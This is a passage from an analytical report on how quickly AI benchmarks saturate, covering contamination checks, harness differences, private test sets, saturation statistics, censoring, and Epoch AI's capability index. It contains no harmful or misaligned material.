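Some precautions stop a model from copying answers during the test. In its own runs, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. These steps don't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. The best check for that is to compare scores on items the developer has with scores on items the developer has never had.

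FrontierMath allows such a comparison because OpenAI paid for the test and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. They did worse:

| Model | Tier 4 problems OpenAI had | Tier 4 problems held back |
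|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. The held-back problems may be easier, though, and groups this small could hide a modest advantage. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% on held-back problems, but Epoch AI found neither that difference nor the one on Tier 4 statistically significant.

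GPT-6 Astra's score leaves much less room for doubt. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, so a score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of them. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 that Epoch AI held back, 13 of the held-back problems remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Exposure can't explain those solutions unless OpenAI has since gained access to more problems.

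Even when a benchmark's questions are private, published mathematics can make them easier to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know of the preprint. Using published results is a legitimate way to do mathematics, but the solution took less original reasoning than the problem was meant to require.

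### Two harnesses, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then got 38.3% with its own setup, which would put the model ahead of Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official harness. OpenAI claimed in its headline that the score had tripled, but 38.3% is nearly five times the official score, so OpenAI may have measured the gain from a different starting point.

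OpenAI had switched on retained reasoning, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and compaction, which summarises old parts of a long game. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action and cut off the old parts.

Both settings matter in a game whose rules the player has to discover. Suppose a model works out on move 5 that red tiles are deadly. If that reasoning disappears before move 6, the model may have to rediscover the rule, possibly by trying another red tile. The wasted actions lower its score because ARC-AGI-3 grades efficiency.

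OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures a model together with the software around it. It objected that ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. It has also argued that a future system with general intelligence shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks.

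Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, has since moved somewhat closer to OpenAI's position. He still rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder interprets this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

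Chollet's distinction is sensible for dating mastery. People who use a model get its memory features too, so a score with those features, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, is the right one for the claim that an AI system could do the task by a certain date. ARC Prize tested the models at the launch in March 2026 without those features, and some of them would presumably have scored higher with them, so the 99.9% is the wrong figure for measuring how much the models improved. The right comparison is between 0.50% at the launch and Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness in September.

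FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3. According to a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini included one FrontierMath score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch AI then retested the key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

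Running one model on both harnesses shows how much of a gain comes from the harness. This works best with both an old model and a new one, since newer models may make better use of the same harness features.

### Training for a known kind of puzzle

Once a test's format is public, a developer can make thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Anthropic may have done this before Claude Opus 5 set its ARC-AGI-3 record in July 2026.

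ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. It noted that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The model also translated puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

The Decoder compared this with results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 had led Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%, by about ten points. That lead disappeared on Witness, whose puzzles Anthropic could not have prepared for.

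Results on individual games supported the same conclusion. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said one would expect this from training on genre-specific data, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game might be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but did much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

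The squared scoring formula, which magnifies improvements in efficiency, could account for part of the much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3. But it doesn't easily explain why Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on one test and only tied with it on the other. Most likely, Opus 5 did get better at unfamiliar games, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. Detailed results from more private games would settle the question.

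### Moving the questions out of sight

Test makers can also hide the questions before anyone trains on them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and combines the results into one index, announced in September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It released version 5 of the index on 28 October. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that private test sets or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index's weight.

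The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, had 46. Among models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the best score, 32. IT之家 concluded that the benchmark's new version had removed score inflation caused by practice on public questions.

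That may be partly true, but the figures don't establish it. Private material already made up 40% of the index before the September updates were complete, according to a company post copied by the newsletter The Code. So only about a fifth of the weight moved from public to private material. For that fifth alone to add 9 points to the overall gap, its own gap would have had to grow by about 45 points.

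One of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as not private and gives it 10% of the weight, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Version 5 also gave much more weight to long tasks in which the model has to act. The open models may simply be worse at harder work. To separate the two explanations, Artificial Analysis would have to give the same models public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

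The leading model soon changed for a different reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new number one in a post also dated 28 October, and PYMNTS later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65. Those changes came from new models, so they are not evidence for or against contamination.

### From test scores to useful work

A model can write a code repair that passes all the tests but that the project's maintainers would reject. The repair may change far more code than necessary, ignore the project's style or risk breaking something the tests don't cover. The company Cognition designed FrontierCode 2.0 to measure whether a maintainer would be willing to merge a model's change. It has 132 tasks from open-source projects. IT之家 writes that the maintainers do the scoring themselves, but Artificial Analysis describes scoring by tests and by a language model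 that applies a list of criteria. Either way, a change that fails one essential check gets zero.

Scores are far lower by this standard. At the launch of version 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 28%, Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% and GPT-6 Luna 25.2%, although Opus 5.5 scored higher than all three. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had been 80.3%. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how many repairs that pass the tests are unusable. It does show that the date when models master passing the tests shouldn't be treated as the date when they master repairing software.

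AutomationBench-AA is a similar test for office work. It uses 657 private tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model earns credit for each objective it achieves, but gets nothing if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. An ordinary completion score would still give most of the marks to a model that sent the right invoice but also deleted the customer's record.

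Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on a separate collection of unsolved math problems. It solved none of them, even though it was setting records at the time of 50% on FrontierMath's easier tiers and 38% on Tier 4. This result predates Astra and doesn't apply to it, but it shows that a model can do well on problems with known solutions and still fail on unsolved ones.

All these tests simulate or sample work. To find out whether a higher score leads to more output, someone has to compare what people finish with the old system and with the new one, and count the time they spend checking and repairing each system's work.

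### When to accept a finish date

A finish date is reasonably safe if it meets these conditions:

- Experts have checked the items that the best models fail, and some of those they pass, and the finish line is below the resulting ceiling.
- The score clears the line by more than the number of points in doubt.
- The claim names the harness. If it is about improvement, the first and last scores come from the same one.
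- The system does about as well on comparable items that its developer never had.
- Another test of the same skill, with a different format, shows a similar gain.
- If the claim is about work, people who would use the output have judged it acceptable.

By these standards, September 2026 holds up well as the date when AI systems could solve problems like those in FrontierMath Tier 4. The date for reaching 80% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't hold up well, because the margin was under one point and at least one leading model had solved dozens of tasks that should have been nearly impossible. It is fair to say that a system with retained reasoning and compaction finished ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release. Showing that the system is equally good at unfamiliar kinds of games would require a private test like Witness.

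## What large samples of benchmarks show

Nearly all the benchmarks covered so far are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how long AI systems usually take to master a test. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI claimed that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". It cited Humanity's Last Exam, where leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year, but models had still not saturated that exam as of September 2026. Checking such a claim requires a sample of benchmarks chosen without regard to whether, or how quickly, AI systems mastered them.

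### How a benchmark becomes famous

People tend to chart a test after machines have beaten humans on it, and to forget tests on which scores barely moved. Contextual AI says the 2023 charts in its *Plotting Progress in AI* cover "well-known language model evaluation benchmarks".

Reviews of the field can have the same bias. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that where AI systems overtook experts, they repeatedly went from well below expert level to at or above it in about one to two years. Their cases include GPQA and the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also list tasks where people were still far ahead, such as household chores, at which robots succeeded only 12% of the time. Those tasks have no completion time yet, so they can't lengthen the one-to-two-year figure.

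Other kinds of selection make the times look longer. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models failed, so models were unlikely to master it very quickly. Tests that models already pass on the day of release have a time to mastery of zero, but they rarely become well known, and few people would put them on a chart of AI progress. In *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed*, an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker argued that such tests are still useful because they establish what the models can do.

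A benchmark's popularity is also related to who made it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Seven of the popular datasets also had their own leaderboard, while none of the others did.

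### Thousands of benchmarks in vision and language

For their main study, Ott and colleagues used Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. They found 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of these (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few dates to show a trend.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reprints these counts as evidence that saturation is becoming more common. The counts can't support that claim, because they include neither scores nor a comparison between years. They suggest either that researchers tried many benchmarks once or twice and then stopped using them, or that the website missed the later results.

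The website missed many records. Ott and colleagues took 20 datasets, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a random 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 290 such papers in total. The website had records from only 95, or about a third. This estimate is rough because it is based on 14 papers, and the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. Even a few missing records can make a rising curve look flat.

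To compare benchmarks with different units, Ott and colleagues calculated the relative improvement of each new record:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first result)

Suppose the records on a test were 50, 60, 75 and 80. The total gain is 30 points, so the three improvements, as shares of that gain, are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. These shares always add up to 1. A test whose records rose from 98.0 to 98.1, 98.25 and 98.3 would give the same three numbers. The formula therefore measures when the progress came, but not how much there was or how close the systems got to human level.

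Ott and colleagues then sorted the curves by shape, again scaling each one by its own lowest and highest result. They used only curves with at least five records over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the collection. (A benchmark that reports several measures, such as accuracy and precision, has several curves.) A type of neural network that groups similar curves put them into three clusters:

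| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation. But a plateau in these data only means that scores soon came close to the best result anyone had reported. It could count as mastery only if systems had reached the highest score the test allows. Ott and colleagues give two other possible causes: the methods stopped improving, or researchers lost interest.

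Researchers probably often lose interest in benchmarks, since they concentrate on a few datasets. Over the whole website, as many papers used the most popular 10% of language datasets as used the other 90%. In computer vision, as many papers used the most popular 5% as used the rest.

One more result can also turn a plateau into a burst. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at around 34% until early 2024, so a curve drawn then would have shown a plateau well below the 85% target. A curve drawn a year later would have shown stagnation followed by a burst. In the example above, a new record of 95 would raise the total gain from 30 points to 45, and the step from 75 to 80 would no longer look like the end of progress.

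Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, reached almost the opposite conclusion using data from the same website. Their data covered 435 benchmarks and 1,552 record improvements up to November 2021, with an average of fewer than four improvements per benchmark and a maximum of 13. They modelled the size of each improvement on a scale where going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to about 92%. In their fitted model, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

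Erdil and Sevilla took their results to suggest that benchmarks were far from saturated. Their disagreement with Ott and colleagues comes largely from the methods. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, improvements get smaller but never stop, while Ott and colleagues compared each record with the last one in the data. Because each test has so few records, neither method is much use for predicting where scores on an individual benchmark will end up.

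Both studies are also old. Ott and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

### Sixty language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied a smaller but newer sample. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept a benchmark if it appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

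These are mostly benchmarks that companies kept using. If a test saturated within months and companies then stopped reporting it, it probably appeared in fewer than five reports, so the sample may leave out some of the fastest cases.

Their saturation index, S = exp(−R²), depends on how many standard errors (R) separate the best score from the fifth-best. The standard error is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

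Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and m is the effective number of questions, normally the square root of the real number.

Suppose the scores are 0.95 and 0.93 on a test with 400 questions, so m is 20. The standard error is then about 0.075, R is 0.27 and S is 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. If all 400 questions count, the standard error is about 0.017, R is 1.19 and S is 0.24, which they class as low.

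The square root stops the largest tests from dominating. This choice is practical rather than statistical, since 400 separate questions normally carry far more information than 20.

When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five classes. Under their formula a larger m can only lower the index, so the other 49 must have moved to a lower class. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

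By their preferred version of the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a value of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. A high index doesn't always mean that the top models are close to a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but every benchmark meets that condition because they use the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the top models scored only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but the index was slightly lower, at 0.92.

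A test can also stop being hard long before it stops separating models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions so that models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard scored above that range. But scores still ran from 0% to 91.6%, so the test could easily tell most models apart and may be useful for years.

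### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks under 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only 60 benchmarks split into three age groups, chance could easily produce a 12-point gap.

The share rises surprisingly little with age. If tests from every period saturated at the same constant rate, and 43% did so in their first two years, about three quarters should be saturated after five years. The lower figure may mean that newer tests saturate faster. Companies may also have stopped reporting older tests that had saturated, which left the more durable ones in the sample. A benchmark can also become unsaturated if one new model scores well above the rest. The data can't separate these explanations, so the age figures don't establish that saturation has sped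 up.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula depends on the number of questions. With 10,000 questions instead of 400, the scores of 0.95 and 0.93 would give an index of 0.70 instead of 0.93. A bigger test makes small differences between models easier to detect, but models won't necessarily take longer to master it.

The evidence on whether keeping a test private slows saturation is very weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy on a simple count, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Keeping questions private can also prevent contamination, which gives test makers a reason to do it even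 if private tests saturate just as fast.

Expert curation looks more promising. Benchmarks written by crowd workers were more often saturated than those curated by experts. The crowd-written benchmarks were also older, but expert-curated ones had lower saturation even at comparable ages. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated for a long time, but leading models had passed 90% on its first two versions by July 2026.

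Age explains several other apparent patterns. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Benchmarks with documented faults were more often saturated, but they were also almost two years older. Heavily cited benchmarks were also more saturated, although the link was not significant after accounting for age. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, claimed in slides that "cumulative exposure, not visibility, drives convergence". In the paper, however, the group acknowledges that its analysis does not identify the cause.

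### Tests without a finish date

A benchmark that no AI system has mastered has no time to mastery, so people often leave it out of the average. Leaving out these unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored, can make mastery appear to be speeding up when it isn't.

Imagine ten benchmarks released at the start of 2015 and another ten at the start of 2025. In both groups, one benchmark takes one year to master, another takes two, and so on up to ten. At the start of 2027, somebody calculates the average time for each group:

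| | Released in 2015 | Released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered by the start of 2027 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average time of those mastered | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Share mastered within two years | 20% | 20% |

The two groups are identical, but the average seems to have fallen by almost three quarters because it leaves out the eight slower benchmarks from 2025, which AI systems haven't had time to master. Comparing the share of benchmarks mastered within two years avoids this error.

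*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) covers 52 reasoning benchmarks, and at least one family of models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 came out in 2025, 8 in 2024, and 2 earlier. An average of the time taken to pass 80%, based only on the 27, would therefore leave out mainly recent benchmarks and include only the recent ones that models passed quickly. The dates don't show that newer benchmarks are harder, because models have had less time to improve on them.

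Censoring can reverse the apparent direction of a trend as well as exaggerate it. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines how long lines survive in software projects, using data in which three out of four lines were still in place at the end. A regression on the deleted lines alone suggested that one kind of line lasted 77% longer than others. A model that used all the lines found that this kind was removed sooner, though that result was not statistically significant.

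Grouping benchmarks by the year systems mastered them doesn't solve the problem. If the number of new benchmarks starts to double every year, most of the tests mastered in any year will be recent ones, because there are so many of them. If the time needed to master a test were spread evenly from one to ten years, the average for tests mastered in a given year would eventually fall from 5.5 years to about two, even though no test had become easier. The number of vision and language benchmarks grew quickly in the 2010s, according to Ott and colleagues.

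The two-year comparison works only if every benchmark has been out for at least two years. ARC-AGI-2 took 11 months to master, but it came out in March 2025, so it should be excluded until March 2027. Otherwise, benchmarks from 2025 that were mastered quickly would be counted before those that took longer. Requiring a minimum age makes the comparison fair but can exclude much of the data. In the software data, a one-year limit would discard 41% of the lines.

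The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, makes use of the recent cases too. As *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024) explains, it needs only the length of time each case was under observation and whether the event had happened by the end. For benchmarks, the estimated share still unmastered after time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

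There is one factor for each time up to t at which systems mastered a benchmark. In each factor, d is the number mastered at that age and n is the number still open and under observation just before it. (This S has nothing to do with the saturation index.)

If ten benchmarks from the start of 2026 are added to the ten from 2025, with the same lifetimes as before, there are 20 under observation at the age of one year. Systems have mastered two of them by then, so the first factor is 18/20, or 0.9. The nine open benchmarks from 2026 then drop out of the calculation, because nobody has observed them for longer. Of the nine remaining from 2025, systems master one at the age of two, so the second factor is 8/9. The product is 0.8, so 20% are mastered within two years. This is the right answer, and it uses all 20 benchmarks. Dividing the three mastered by 20 would give 15%.

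The estimator assumes that benchmarks that stop being tracked are no harder than those that remain. This is reasonable when tracking stops because the study ended, but it fails when researchers abandon a test because their systems were making no progress. The plateaus on Papers With Code suggest that some researchers do this. Dropping those tests would make mastery look faster than it was.

### Time to human level by release year

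The large studies don't measure how long machines took to match people after a test's release, or whether that time varies with the year of release. Ott and colleagues studied the shapes of curves, Erdil and Sevilla studied the size of improvements, and Akhtar and colleagues studied whether the best models could still be told apart. The charts by Kiela and colleagues and by Contextual AI come closer to measuring this time, but they cover only a few well-known tests, so the selection problem returns.

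The main obstacle is the lack of human scores. Ott and colleagues would have preferred to compare every result with the scores of a trivially simple program and of human experts, but the vast majority of benchmarks lack these scores. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition, partly because they are often unavailable or measured inconsistently.

A better study would list the benchmarks released in several years before looking at their results. It would then take a random sample from each year, give the questions to comparable groups of people, and follow every test for the same length of time. It could also run old and new models on tests that researchers had abandoned. It would have to check for contamination, but the results would help show whether each of these tests was too hard or had merely lost researchers' interest.

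## Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

Even a random sample of benchmarks would include both easy and hard tests. AI systems took 9 months to reach the human score on SQuAD 2.0 and 42 months to reach the gold medallist's score on MATH. They may have improved faster on SQuAD 2.0, or they may have needed less improvement to reach the human score. We can't calculate the speed of progress from these times without knowing how much improvement each test required.

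*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. The method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the research.

### One equation for every score

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then assumes that

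score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, GPT-4.5's at 2.09 and GPT-5's, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.65. The three models should score about 17%, 59% and 93%. If a future model's capability exceeded GPT-5's by as much as GPT-5's exceeds GPT-4.5's, it would score only six points higher than GPT-5, because only about seven points remain to be gained.

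The slope depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope and can separate models over a wider range of ability.

Some tests need an adjustment because their scores don't run from 0% to 100%. On MMLU, blind guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is around 95%, so the midpoint of the curve is at about 60%.

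The equation comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Exam boards normally work with the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the results, even though the questions would be the same.

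### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one. A newer model has taken only the new test, where it scores 73%. If both tests have a slope of 1, the comparison works like this:

1. The old model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Call both of them 0.
2. A score of 12% means that C − D is about −2, so the new test has a difficulty of 2.
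3. A score of 73% means that C − D is about 1, so the newer model has a capability of 3.
4. The newer model should therefore score σ(3), or about 95%, on the old test.

The old model is the only link between the two tests, so any error in its score also affects the newer model's estimated capability. If a better harness had raised the old model's score on the new test from 12% to 27%, the new test's estimated difficulty would be 1 and the newer model's estimated capability would be 2.

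With real data there are many links, and they never agree perfectly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

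The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores are enough to show that the test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the difficulty. The harness also varies, because Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way but took the other results from outside sources.

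A single number can't describe everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The equation still fits most tests well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explains an average of 71% of the variation between models.

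### The trend from 2023 to 2025

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress.

Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, and the median increase in capability was 0.54 units a year. Adding the few available results from 2019 to 2022 lowered the rate to 0.42. The method does not assume that capability rises with time, because it estimates capabilities without using release dates.

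To give the units a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. They fitted a line through about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Using scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher R² of 0.97, but that fit included only about ten models.

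By this formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about every four months at the usual rate. The doubling time is given as five months in the paper's main text but calculated as four in a footnote.

### From units to ECI points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation but rescales the scores to more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. The scores 2.65 and 150 therefore differ only in their units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

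In Ho and colleagues' table, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the second. One unit therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 to 16 points a year. The conversion is approximate because the index's data and the method for fitting its equation have since changed.

The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The original method produced a single best estimate for each capability, difficulty and slope. The current method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, produces a range of plausible values for each and allows some benchmarks to have noisier results than others. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and ceilings, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of how good the model is.

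The published ECI is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI measures every other model relative to them, not because it is certain how capable they are.

The index has no maximum and no true zero, so a model with an ECI of 150 isn't 15% more capable than one with 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that other quantities can grow at a different rate from the index. When the ECI came out, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

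### How long a benchmark should last

The equation also gives a formula for a benchmark's lifetime. Turning it around gives

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D),

where s is the score and the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If the best models' capability rises by r units a year, the logit of the best score rises by αr a year. The time to get from a score of s₁ to a score of s₂ is therefore

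(logit s₂ − logit s₁) / (αr).

At the measured rate of 0.55 and an illustrative slope of 4, models would take 5.14 / (4 × 0.55), or 2.3 years, to go from 5% to 90% on a test. If they started at 25%, they would reach 90% in 1.5 years. With a slope of 8, going from 5% to 90% would take 1.2 years.

Difficulty has dropped out of this formula, but it still determines the first score. If C₀ is the best model's capability on the day the test comes out, the time from release to a finish line of s₂ is

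(D − C₀ + logit(s₂)/α) / r.

The difference D − C₀ is how far beyond current models the test's makers set its difficulty. At a rate of 0.55 units per year, each additional 0.1 units of difficulty adds about two months to the time models need to master the test.

Benchmark lifetimes can therefore get shorter even if AI progress doesn't speed up. If first scores averaged 5% on one decade's tests and 25% on the next decade's, lifetimes would fall from 2.3 years to 1.5 at the same rate of progress. Making the questions more similar in difficulty would also shorten lifetimes.

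Harder tests can hide an acceleration in the same way. If the rate doubled to 1.1 units a year, a test that started at 25% would last nine months instead of 18. But if the makers responded by writing tests about 0.8 units harder, those tests would start at about 1% and still last 18 months. Ho and colleagues found that the difficulty of new benchmarks has risen over time.

The formula contains only the product αr, so a single test isn't enough to tell whether scores rose quickly because of a steep slope or fast progress. The table gives this product for six tests, calculated from scores and dates earlier in the report.

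| Test | First score | Later score | Months between | Rise in logit per year (αr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 70 | 87 | 14 | 0.9 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 94.8% | 42 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 80% | 15 | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 61.4% | 20 | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 84.6% | 9 | 6.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | at least 90% | at most 14 | at least 4.4 |

Systems took at least as long on GLUE as on FrontierMath Tier 4, but their logit scores rose only about a fifth as far. This does not by itself show a large acceleration, because logit scores also rose at least three times as fast on FrontierMath as on Humanity's Last Exam, which models took over much the same period. If one rate of progress applied to both tests, their slopes must differ at least threefold. Alternatively, models may have improved faster at mathematics than at the exam's specialist questions, in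 which case a single capability number would not show the difference.

Epoch AI's own estimates of slope vary almost as widely. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the ECI scale, at 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, that would take 2.3 years on WeirdML and under 11 months on ARC-AGI.

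The estimates for ARC-AGI also help explain why it stayed difficult for so long, assuming they refer to the first version, which Ho and colleagues used. The fitted curve predicts a score of about 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and about 72% for GPT-5, released 14 months later in August 2025. The test came out in 2019, and general language models spent most of the time between then and GPT-5's release on the flat bottom of the curve, where even large improvements hardly change the score.

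### Lewis's objection

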